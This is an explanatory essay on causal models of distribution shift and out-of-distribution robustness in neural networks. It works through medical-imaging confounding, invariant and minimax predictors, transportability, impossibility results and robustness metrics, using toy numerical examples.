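# Causal approaches to out-of-distribution robustness of neural networks, and what intervention-based evaluation can and cannot reveal

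## Background: distribution shift, causal models and interventions

Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is the ability of a neural network to stay accurate on data from a different probability distribution than its training data. For example, a network may be trained on images from two hospitals and then used in a third. Each setting, such as a hospital, a camera or a year, is called a domain, and a difference between the training distribution and the later one is called a distribution shift. One line of research uses causal models, which describe how data are generated as well as how they correlate. It treats a shift as an intervention on the data-generating process and relies heavily on stress tests, in which an experimenter changes chosen aspects of an input and measures how predictions or accuracy change.

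### A pneumonia detector in a new hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image-recognition networks on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 films from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. After training on NIH and Mount Sinai films together, a network reached an AUC of 0.931 on unseen films from those two systems and 0.815 on films from Indiana. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.)

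Much of the jointly trained network's score of 0.931 reflected which hospital a film came from, not signs of disease in the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so a rule that ignored the film and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861. Networks could also identify the hospital from the film with over 99.9% accuracy. The jointly trained network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. A tenfold difference in prevalence between the hospitals raised the score on films from those hospitals, but not on films from Indiana.

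The Indiana figures are unreliable because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, and networks trained on films from a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital. The experiment with controlled prevalence is better evidence, and it suggests a spurious correlation, which is an association between a feature and the label that may not hold in other domains. Here the feature is whatever in the film identifies the hospital.

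Changing the equipment alone can cause similar losses. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) used breast-cancer slides from one Dutch hospital, all with the same standard stain, and varied the scanner. Detectors of dividing cells averaged an F1 score (which combines missed cells and false alarms; 1 is perfect) of 0.683 on images from the scanner they were trained on and 0.359 on images from another. The size of the loss depends on the kind of image. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports losses in eleven of fourteen settings, with the largest in MRI and very little effect in CT.

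### What ordinary training guarantees

Nothing malfunctioned in the training of these networks. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method, picks the function with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. Write x for an input, y for its label, f for the predictor and ℓ for the loss, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With m training examples, ERM minimizes

R_emp(f) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

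This average stands in for the expected loss on new cases, R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], which nobody can compute because nobody knows the distribution P(X, Y). Statistical learning theory connects the two. In the version that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) give in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, with probability at least 1 − δ every f in the chosen class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √( [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m ).

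Here h, which measures the flexibility of the class, is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is 3. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.06, so a line that misclassifies 10% of the training examples will, with 95% confidence, misclassify at most about 16% of new ones.

The bound holds only if the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same P. More data shrinks the square-root term, but R(f) is still the error under P, so the bound does not limit the error under any other distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of a vision system that fails to recognize a cow on a beach. If grass helps predict "cow" in the training photographs, the ERM objective does not favour the animal's shape over the grass. The hospital's signature lowered the average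 error on the pooled X-rays in the same way.

### Which part of the distribution changes

A joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and the usual names for shifts record which factor moves.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) discusses the example of a network that outlines prostate tumours in MRI scans. The network is trained mostly on scans of younger men and then used on scans of older men, whose prostates differ in size and appearance. This is covariate shift if radiologists would outline any given scan the same way as before. The network can still fail, because a function that fits finite data may be accurate only where training inputs were plentiful, as Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*.

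In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a certain shadow on a chest film is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia where the prevalence is 34.2%, and an 11% chance where it is 1.2%. The right prediction differs even though the disease looks the same in both places. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the prediction by putting it into Bayes' rule.

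Label shift therefore also changes P(Y|X). Concept shift is treated as a separate kind of shift, in which the relation between input and label itself changes, for example when two clinics follow different rules for where a lesion ends. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from that of image acquisition in multiple sclerosis scans from four centres and seven annotators. Using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines, they attributed 7.4% (± 8.9%) to annotation when the test crossed annotators, and 6.5% (± 9.1%) to acquisition when it crossed centres. Both spreads are wider than the averages, so neither average is a good guide to a particular pair of clinics. According to Castro and colleagues, without assumptions about how the rules changed, the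 only remedies are to align the labels or annotate again.

A new scanner doesn't fit neatly into any of these definitions. To handle it, Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's actual anatomy and treat the image X as an imperfect measurement of Z. The new scanner changes P(X|Z), which they call acquisition shift.

Natural shifts arise without anyone targeting the network. For example, a street-sign classifier may encounter unfamiliar signs and languages in another country (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021, *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*). An adversarial attack is an alteration that someone designs to make a particular predictor err. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) classes such an attack as one special manipulation of the causes of the input.

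### A causal model with three variables

Both factorizations are equally valid in probability theory, but a structural causal model distinguishes them because it specifies which variable causes which. The model has one equation per variable, which expresses the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. It also specifies a distribution for the noise. Each equation is a mechanism, and the model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

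A toy model of the X-ray case needs only three variables. H is the hospital, Y is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and X is the film, reduced to a single brightness score. The arrows are H → Y, H → X and Y → X. The arrow H → Y means that the proportion of films from patients with pneumonia differs between hospitals, not that hospitals cause pneumonia. The prevalences below roughly match those of Mount Sinai and NIH, and the other numbers are invented.

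- H := 0 or 1, by the toss of a fair coin
- Y := 1 with probability 0.34 if H = 1, and with probability 0.01 if H = 0
- X := 2Y + 3H + U, where U is independent noise with mean zero

In the observed data, 97% of films that show pneumonia come from hospital 1, so their average brightness is 2 + 3 × 0.97, or about 4.9. Among the other films, 40% come from hospital 1, so the average is 3 × 0.4, or 1.2. Films that show pneumonia are therefore brighter by about 3.7 on average.

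**Intervening.** Now imagine giving patients pneumonia regardless of hospital. The intervention do(Y = 1) replaces the equation for Y with the constant 1 and leaves the other two equations alone, which removes the arrow from H to Y. Half the films now come from each hospital, and the average brightness is 3.5. Under do(Y = 0) it is 1.5. The effect of the disease on the film is 2, as the third equation requires. In symbols, the two calculations differ in one term:

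P(x | y) = Σₕ P(h | y) P(x | y, h), whereas P(x | do(y)) = Σₕ P(h) P(x | y, h).

Seeing pneumonia is evidence about the hospital. Imposing it is not, so P(h) takes the place of P(h | y).

Suppose a film from hospital 1 shows pneumonia and has a brightness of 5.4. A counterfactual question is how bright this same film would have been if the patient had been healthy. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give three steps for answering such questions. We first infer the noise from the observation, U = 5.4 − 2 − 3 = 0.4. We then replace the equation for Y with Y := 0, and finally recompute X as 0 + 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. This differs from the interventional average of 1.5 because it keeps the hospital and the noise of this one case. If we instead set H to 0 and hold Y at 1, we get a counterfactual input with a brightness of 2.4, which is the film the same sick patient would have had at the other hospital.

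Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges the three kinds of question in a hierarchy: answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. If nobody had recorded the hospital, a million more films would only make the estimate of 3.7 more precise. If the hospital is recorded, the second formula recovers the 2, provided that the graph is right. This graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, and Pearl notes that the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions of such a graph. Counterfactual questions require still more information, because answering them takes the equations themselves and nobody can observe a film that was never taken.

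### Causes and effects of the label

In the toy model, the film is an effect of the disease. Features that are effects of the label are called anti-causal, and features that cause the label are called causal. Much of image recognition runs in the anti-causal direction. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image that the classifier receives.

Castro and colleagues distinguish causal from anti-causal prediction by asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, so a network that predicts the biopsy result from the photograph works anti-causally. The edit could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" from the same photograph, so a network that predicts the verdict works causally. Some labels are hard to classify this way. Zech and colleagues,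 for example, took theirs from radiologists' reports, which may draw on blood tests as well as the film.

A single task can also use both causes and effects of the target as features. For example, a model might predict lung cancer from smoking history (a cause) and a cough (an effect). *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies this mixed case and shows that covariate shift then requires that the domain not act directly on the effect features. Assuming covariate shift therefore involves a causal assumption.

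The direction of causation matters because of an assumption that Schölkopf and colleagues call independence of mechanism and input. It states that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. Under this assumption, if X causes Y, a change in P(X) is no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), as in covariate shift. If Y causes X, P(X|Y) is stable and P(Y|X) changes with the prevalence of Y, as it did for the shadow on the chest film.

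### Confounding and selection

The hospital in the toy model is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that creates an association between them beyond any effect of one on the other. It accounts for the gap between 3.7 and 2.

Digital pathology has the same problem on a large scale. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, holds slides from more than 140 institutions, but each site code identifies one combination of institution and cancer type, so the code reveals the cancer type. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large pretrained networks that turn slide images into vectors for other classifiers to use. They classified each image by its nearest neighbours among those vectors, then examined the neighbours behind the errors. With the network Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours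 from the wrongly predicted class came from the same medical centre as the image, compared with 20% expected by chance. Newer models still have this problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes further training on matched images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners. This training reduced the medical centre's influence on all seven networks studied but did not eliminate it.

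Selection can also create associations. Suppose a benchmark includes only scans that are sharp or show a tumour. Every blurred scan in the benchmark then shows a tumour, even if blur and tumours are unrelated among patients in general. Inclusion is a common effect of the two, so looking only at included scans makes them correlated. Milder selection is common. For example, doctors biopsy only the moles that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels misrepresents moles in general. According to Castro and colleagues, selection on the image alone leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, and selection on the label alone behaves like label shift. Selection on both can create a spurious correlation that is hard to remove without knowing how the selection worked.

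Holding a common cause fixed, as when comparing films within one hospital, removes the association that the cause produces, but holding a common effect fixed creates an association. Correlations alone are not always enough to tell a common cause from a common effect, so choosing what to hold fixed requires knowing how the data were generated.

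## Why a distribution shift can be treated as an intervention

A structural causal model splits a joint distribution into one factor per variable, and each factor describes that variable given its direct causes:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Πᵢ P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ).

For the toy X-ray model, the product is P(h) P(y | h) P(x | y, h), where each factor corresponds to one mechanism. The causal approach assumes that a new domain replaces a few mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. If both hospitals buy new scanners, P(x | y, h) changes while P(h) and P(y | h) do not. An intervention also replaces some mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged, so the mathematics of interventions applies even to shifts that nobody caused on purpose.

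### From separate mechanisms to a stable predictor

This assumption, known as modularity or autonomy, is much older than deep learning. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, cite the economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 work for it and give an example. Alcohol changes brain activity, which determines reaction time. The effect of alcohol on the brain may differ between people while the effect of brain activity on reaction time stays the same. A model that predicts reaction time from the relevant brain signals then also works for a new person, but one that uses the number of beers may not.

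A fitted regression does not establish modularity. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, considers the equation Y = γX + ε with independent normal noise. As a statistical model, it describes only the joint distribution of X and Y, and a model in which Y causes X can produce the same distribution. To conclude that raising X would raise Y, one must assume that a physical process turns X into Y and keeps working when somebody changes X.

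We can apply modularity to prediction by adding a variable E for the domain to the graph, with an arrow from E to every variable whose mechanism differs between domains. The crucial assumption is that no arrow runs from E to Y. If we also assume that Y = g(direct causes) + e, where the noise e is independent of those causes, then the predictor g is wrong by exactly e, and its mean squared error is the variance of e, which is the same in every domain. If the size of the noise depends on the causes, the error can vary between domains, but g is still the best predictor that uses only those causes.

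Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, call a set of features invariant if the distribution of the target Y given those features is the same in every domain. They assume that some subset of the features is invariant, which is weaker than the covariate shift assumption that the full set is. The direct causes of Y are an invariant subset as long as nothing intervenes on Y.

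### A two-feature example

Suppose Y has one observed cause, X₁, and one observed effect, X₂:

- X₁ is standard normal
- Y = X₁ + e
- X₂ = Y + n + d

The noise terms e and n are independent and standard normal. X₂ could be the reading of an instrument that measures Y, with d as its calibration error. In training, d = 0.

With enough training data, ERM finds the best predictor for d = 0. The difference X₂ − X₁ then equals e + n, and on average half of it is e. The best prediction is therefore X₁ + (X₂ − X₁)/2, or (X₁ + X₂)/2. In a new domain with calibration error d, this predictor misses Y by

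Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = (e − n − d)/2,

so its mean squared error is (1 + 1 + d²)/4 = 0.5 + d²/4. The causal predictor X₁ misses Y by e, so its error is 1 whatever d is.

In training, the causal predictor has twice the error of the ordinary predictor. It has the lower error only when the calibration error d exceeds about 1.41 standard deviations of the noise (d² > 2). At d = 1 the ordinary predictor still has the lower error, at 0.75, but at d = 3 its error is 2.75, far higher than the causal predictor's.

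The causal predictor can also do better on average. If d varies across new domains with mean zero and variance s², the ordinary predictor's average error is 0.5 + s²/4, which exceeds the causal predictor's error of 1 when s² is above 2. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related result for a model in which the strength of the link from Y to its effect varies between domains. If the strengths average zero, the invariant predictor does at least as well on average as a regression on the pooled data. If their average is not zero, this still holds when the domains differ enough.

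### The minimax property

The standard argument for causal predictors concerns the worst domain. A minimax predictor is one whose largest error over a family of possible domains is as small as possible:

minimize over f: sup over domains E[(Y − f(X))²].

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues take an invariant set S and show that the average of Y given the features in S is the minimax predictor over essentially all distributions in which Y depends on those features as it did in training. The proof pairs each domain in this family with a second one that has the same joint distribution of Y and the features in S, but in which the other features carry no further information about Y. No predictor can beat the average of Y given S in the second domain. A predictor that also uses the other features may therefore do better in some domains, but its worst-case error is at least as large. When S is the set of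 direct causes of Y, the causal predictor minimizes worst-case error over arbitrary interventions on the other variables. In the two-feature example, the error of any linear predictor that puts weight on X₂ grows without bound as d increases.

Worst cases are a more realistic concern when people react to the predictor. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes an insurer who prices car policies using the car's colour and number of safety features. Installing safety features lowers both the customer's premium and the risk of a claim, while choosing another colour may lower only the premium.

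But many shifts are limited in size, and the causal predictor is then usually not minimax. Predictors of the form X₁ + w(X₂ − X₁), where w = 0 gives the causal predictor and w = 1/2 the ordinary one, have error (1 − w)² + w²(1 + d²). If |d| never exceeds D, the worst-case error is smallest at w = 1/(2 + D²). For D = 2, this gives w = 1/6 and a worst-case error of 0.83, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. Anchor regression, a training method for linear models, finds compromises of this kind.

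Such a compromise depends on getting the limit right. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a predictor is minimax for a set of interventions on the features, its worst-case error on any subset of those interventions is no larger than the causal function's. Outside the set, it can do worse than the causal function. For example, the predictor with weight 1/6 has a larger error than the causal one once |d| exceeds about 3.16.

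A robust predictor can sometimes use the effects of Y as well. Suppose we add a second instrument, X₃ = Y + m, where m is standard normal noise and the calibration is the same in every domain. The predictor (X₁ + X₃)/2 has an error of 0.5 for every d, half that of X₁ alone. Kühne and colleagues study the general version of such a set, called the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that no intervention reaches, and the other direct causes of those effects. They prove that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the direct causes in every domain where Y's mechanism is intact.

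In practice it may be unclear which effects are safe to use. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom is known to shift with skin tone, and another may or may not shift. Using only the causes of the disease is safe, but if the second symptom is stable, it discards a useful predictor.

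Even the stable blanket is not always minimax. In a counterexample by Kühne and colleagues, Y is a fair coin toss and interventions can change how one of its effects, X₂, arises. Another effect, X₁, always equals Y when X₂ = 0 but has, say, a 10% chance of differing from Y when X₂ = 1. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always gives a probability of one half, with a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses X₁ and X₂ has an error of at most 0.09 under every allowed intervention, because the interventions cannot remove much of the information about Y in X₁. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) addresses a similar problem by searching for the subset of stable features with the smallest worst-case loss.

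### When Y's own mechanism changes

All these guarantees assume that the new domain does not change Y's mechanism, which training data cannot confirm. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption about the test domain, and they doubt that anything nontrivial can be proved without an assumption of this type.

We can test the premise in the two-feature example by setting the instrument's calibration error back to zero and letting Y = X₁ + e + d. The causal predictor now misses by e + d, so its error is 1 + d². The ordinary predictor misses by (e − n + d)/2, so its error is 0.5 + d²/4. At d = 2 the errors are 5 and 1.5, and the causal predictor has the larger error at every value of d. X₂ is an effect of Y and moves with it, so the ordinary predictor, which uses X₂, captures half of the change.

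The result is different when the labelling changes. Suppose Y stays the same, but a new clinic records Y + d as the label. X₂ depends on the true Y and does not change with the label, so neither predictor is protected from this change.

| What changes by d | Error of X₁ | Error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of X₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equation for X₂ | 1 | 0.5 + d²/4 |
| Equation for Y | 1 + d² | 0.5 + d²/4 |
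| Recorded label only | 1 + d² | 0.5 + d² |

The causal predictor can perform best in only one of the four rows, so anyone arguing for it needs a reason to think that the effects of Y will shift a lot.

When a hidden confounder affects both X and Y, a distribution shift can change P(Y|X) even if the equation for Y stays the same. Let H be an unrecorded common cause, with X = H + u and Y = X + H + e, where H, u and e are independent and standard normal. ERM predicts 1.5X, because a high X is also evidence of a high H, and has a mean squared error of 1.5. The causal function, which gives the effect of X alone, predicts X and has an error of 2. If a new domain assigns X at random with the same variance as before, X no longer carries information about H, and the error of ERM rises to 2.5 while that of the causal function stays at 2. If instead the mean of H rises by d, the error is 1.5 + d²/4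 for ERM and 2 + d² for the causal function, so ERM is more accurate for every d.

Hidden causes are easy to overlook. Kühne and colleagues worked with a laboratory light tunnel for which a partial causal graph is available. If that graph were complete, certain sensor readings would be independent given the colour of the light source. The data contradicted this in most training environments, and the researchers suspect a hidden common cause such as background lighting.

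**Selection.** Domains may also differ in which cases enter the data. Suppose a clinic in the two-feature example records only patients with Y above zero. Among recorded patients with X₁ = 0, the average of Y is about 0.80, whereas the causal predictor gives 0. Selection has changed the relation between X₁ and Y in the recorded data without changing any equation.

### How often P(Y|X) changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of the accuracy lost in real shifts comes from a change in P(Y|X). They used five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records, and mostly compared places, such as one state with another. To separate this loss from the loss caused by a change in P(X), they reweighted both domains to the same distribution over inputs that are common in each. Any remaining difference in accuracy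 must then come from P(Y|X).

They examined 169 pairs of training and test domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for most of the loss in 80% of the pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87.2% according to its results section. For a model trained on New York taxi rides and tested in Bogotá, these changes accounted for the entire drop of 16.1 points. When the researchers compared years instead of places, using New York data on public health insurance from 2010 and 2017, the changes accounted for 13% of a 6.4-point drop.

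Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause many of these changes, and they tested this in one case. A model trained to predict income in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency, which the census records but the dataset had left out, reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same feature did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, so a variable that stabilizes the relation in one new domain may not do so in another.

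P(Y|X) can change even when Y's mechanism does not, because X here includes every recorded feature, including possible effects of Y. In the two-feature example, a miscalibrated instrument changes the best prediction from (X₁ + X₂)/2 to (X₁ + X₂ − d)/2, but the equation for Y and the causal predictor stay the same. These figures therefore do not measure how often Y's mechanism changes, and they combine shifts to which a causal predictor is robust with shifts to which it is not. They do rule out ordinary covariate shift as a general description of tabular data.

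Liu and colleagues expect fewer such changes in image recognition, because people often label images by looking at them, and an image usually contains most of the information needed to label it. They did not test this on images.

### Images as effects of the label

When the image is an effect of the label, as when the label is a biopsy result, a predictor that used only the label's direct causes would ignore the image and return the base rate. In this setting, the mechanism that produces the image is the one that could stay stable.

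Zhang and colleagues base their argument about neural networks on this mechanism. In their graph, an image X has three kinds of cause: the label Y, factors M that somebody can manipulate (such as the position of a handwritten digit), and remaining factors Z (such as writing style). A shift is an intervention on M. It leaves P(x | y, m, z) unchanged, so a model that has learned this mechanism can infer the manipulation from the image and correct for it. In the toy X-ray model, this would mean subtracting the hospital's contribution, 3H, before judging a film's brightness.

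An ordinary classifier has no such step. Zhang and colleagues report that a network trained on centred digits fails on shifted ones. Adding vertically shifted digits to the training set helped with vertical shifts but made the network worse on horizontal ones. Their definition of a valid manipulation excludes interventions on Y, since these change the correct answer. The argument therefore covers changes in how an image is produced, but not changes in the labelling rules.

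### Transportability

Invariance is a special case of transportability. A quantity is transportable if one can compute it uniquely for a new domain from data on the old one, given a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ. As Kostin and colleagues explain, an invariant prediction is the simplest example, because its value is the same in both domains. Other quantities need a formula, such as Bayes' rule when correcting for label shift.

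In the two-feature example, suppose only the calibration of X₂ can differ between domains. The average of Y given X₁ is then transportable, but the average given both features is not, because it equals (X₁ + X₂ − d)/2 and the training data don't determine the new d. With unlabelled data from the new domain, d can be calculated as the average of X₂ − X₁, so the corrected prediction becomes computable and its error returns to 0.5.

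This correction depends on having the right graph. If the equation for Y had shifted by d instead, X₁ and X₂ would have exactly the same joint distribution, and X₂ − X₁ would still average d, so no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish the two cases. But the right prediction would be (X₁ + X₂ + d)/2. Someone who assumed a calibration error would subtract d/2 instead of adding it, and their error would be 0.5 + d², or 4.5 at d = 2.

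Sometimes the data and the graph put bounds on a quantity but don't determine its exact value. Work on partial transportability extends worst-case guarantees to such cases. For example, if engineers can guarantee that the calibration error is at most 2 in either direction, the best prediction lies within 1 of (X₁ + X₂)/2, even without data from the new domain.

Labelled cases from the new domain can show which predictor is better when the graph doesn't determine this. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing reliably between two candidate predictors requires on the order of 1/Δ labelled cases, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors in the new domain. In the example, Δ is 0.5 when the calibration error is 2 and 0.0625 when it is 1.5. The smaller difference requires about eight times as many cases, though a wrong choice also adds less error.

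### When generalization is impossible

Christiansen and colleagues ask when training data contain enough information to find a nearly minimax predictor. In their setting, Y equals f(X) plus a term that depends on noise and on hidden variables H, which may also influence X. Interventions change X, or an observed variable A that affects Y only through X, but leave the equations for Y and H fixed. Two models may imply the same distribution of observed training data but different effects of an intervention. Generalization is possible only if a single predictor's worst-case error is close to the lowest achievable in each of the models that imply the same training distribution.

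If at least one of the possible interventions makes X independent of H, the causal function f is minimax. The remaining difficulty is identifying f from the training data. The impossibility results cover three situations.

- **Unrestricted use of hidden variables.** Suppose an intervention sets X to a multiple of H. Anyone who knew the scale of H could then use X to cancel H's contribution to Y. Christiansen and colleagues construct models in which this scale leaves no trace in the training data, so nobody can find the best predictor. Any linear predictor other than the causal one can be arbitrarily far from the best worst case.
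- **Inputs outside the training range.** Suppose f may be any continuous function and an intervention moves X to values that never occurred in training. Two functions can agree on every training input and differ by any amount elsewhere. This holds even if the data identify f perfectly within the training range.
- **New values of a variable that drives X.** If A takes values outside its training range and may affect X through any continuous function, the resulting shift in X is unpredictable. With hidden confounding, generalization then fails even if f is linear. A similar problem can arise when A is a category, such as a hospital, and the new domain is a category absent from training.

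Causal knowledge alone does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The two-feature example avoided the problem by assuming straight lines, which extend beyond the data in only one way. A large neural network can represent many functions that agree on the data but differ beyond it, so it could use exactly the right causal features and still fail on extreme values of them.

Limits on how steep f can be give a weaker guarantee. Suppose its slope never exceeds K, interventions move X at most a distance δ beyond the training range, and at least one intervention makes X independent of H. Any function in this class that matches f within the training range then has a worst-case squared error within

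4δ²K² + 4δK√V

of the best possible, where V is the variance of the part of Y that X does not determine. With K = 1, V = 1 and inputs half a unit outside the range, the margin is 3. If every intervention makes X independent of H, the second term disappears and the margin is 1, which is still as large as the variance of the noise.

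## Defining robustness as variation in performance across domains

Whether the causal or the ordinary predictor in the two-feature example is more robust depends on the definition of robustness. In their review of computer vision, Drenkow and colleagues note that researchers use "robustness" to mean accuracy on held-out data, stable accuracy on altered images, or resistance to attack. They also note that formal definitions are rare outside work on adversarial attacks.

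### Robustness of what, and to what

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition broad enough to cover most of these uses. They treat robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The target might be a network's accuracy after deployment, and the modifier the distribution of its inputs. A claim of robustness also needs a range, meaning the changes to the modifier that count, and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable change in the target. A target T is robust to a modifier M over the range D with tolerance α if

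dist(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where dist measures how far the target moves from its initial state. Suppose the target is the mean squared error of the ordinary predictor, which starts at 0.5, and the modifier is the calibration error d. With a tolerance of 0.3, the predictor is robust over the range from 0 to 1, where its error rises to at most 0.75. It is not robust over the range from 0 to 3, where its error reaches 2.75.

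A robustness claim requires only that the target would stay stable if someone intervened, whether or not anyone does. Every value in the range counts equally, however unlikely, so the claim fails if even one value changes the target by more than the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote see little point in a range that includes every possible distribution, because some distribution will always make a given model fail. The right tolerance depends on the use, and they would set it lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent publishers.

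They also argue that the question only makes sense for a model that already predicts well on its training distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this condition in *RoboCasa-Shift*, a benchmark for household robots. They tested a robot policy under shifts only on tasks where it had succeeded in at least 12 of 20 unaltered runs, which left 4 of 16 tasks. They didn't test two other policies under shifts because those had succeeded in 1 and 2 of 40 unaltered runs.

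### Five formulas

The simplest measure is the shift gap,

acc_new(f) − acc_train(f),

where acc_train and acc_new are the accuracies of the predictor f in the training domain and in a new one. A negative gap is a loss.

Worst-domain risk looks at a whole set F of domains. If R_e(f) is the expected loss in domain e, it is

max over e in F of R_e(f).

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) points out that the choice of F, the set of domains, is an assumption about which domains the predictor may meet. Adding mixtures of domains already in F makes no difference, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts.

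The same paper also uses the variance of risk across m domains,

(1/m) Σₑ (R_e(f) − R̄(f))²,

where R̄ is the average of the m risks. It is zero when the predictor has the same expected loss everywhere. The paper warns that some domains are noisier than others, so a method that pushes the risks together may produce equally bad predictions in all of them.

These three measures compare whole domains, which may differ in many ways at once. The average causal effect isolates one factor V, such as exposure time. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, define it as

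ACE(V: v → v′) = E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)],

where M is a performance measure, say 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. They call a network robust to V when this effect is close to zero.

The effect can differ from the shift gap even when the new domain includes the change in V. Suppose a clinic's instrument in the two-feature example has a calibration error of 1 but no random noise. The calibration error adds 0.25 to the ordinary predictor's mean squared error and the missing noise removes 0.25, so the error stays at 0.5 and the gap is zero. The calibration effect is still 0.25, and it will appear in any clinic whose instrument is both miscalibrated and noisy.

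Effective robustness compares a model with other models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from the observation that networks with higher accuracy on a standard test set usually have higher accuracy on a shifted one too. They therefore fit a baseline β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard network with a given standard accuracy, and define

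ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_train(f)).

The fit is a straight line after each accuracy x has been replaced by log(x/(1 − x)).

| Measure | Target | Modifier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift gap | Accuracy | Data distribution | One new domain |
| Worst-domain risk | Expected loss | Data distribution | Every domain in F |
| Variance of risk | Expected loss | Data distribution | The m domains sampled |
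| Average causal effect | Accuracy or another performance measure | One factor V | Two values of V |
| Effective robustness | Accuracy relative to a baseline | Data distribution | One new domain |

Two of the five measures fit Freiesleben and Grote's definition only loosely. Worst-domain risk has no initial state, so it measures stability only after one subtracts the risk in the training domain. Effective robustness compares a network with other models, so a network with ρ = 0 may lose 20 points of accuracy if standard networks lose as much.

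### The two-feature example again

The table below applies the measures to the causal predictor, the ordinary predictor and a third that always predicts zero. Each comparison uses two domains, the training domain with d = 0 and a new one with d = 1 or d = 3. Only the calibration changes between them, so the rise in error is also the average causal effect of calibration on the squared error. Y has a variance of 2, so the constant predictor has an error of 2 for every value of d.

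| Measure | X₁ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Worst-domain error, d = 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Worst-domain error, d = 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 2 |
| Rise in error, d = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rise in error, d = 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Variance of error, d = 1 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Variance of error, d = 3 | 0 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Effective robustness, d = 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective robustness, d = 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

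At d = 1, the ordinary predictor has the lowest worst-domain error, but the causal predictor is better on every measure of variation. At d = 3, the causal predictor beats the ordinary one on all of these measures. The rise in error and the variance don't distinguish the causal predictor from the constant one, although the constant predictor's error is twice as large.

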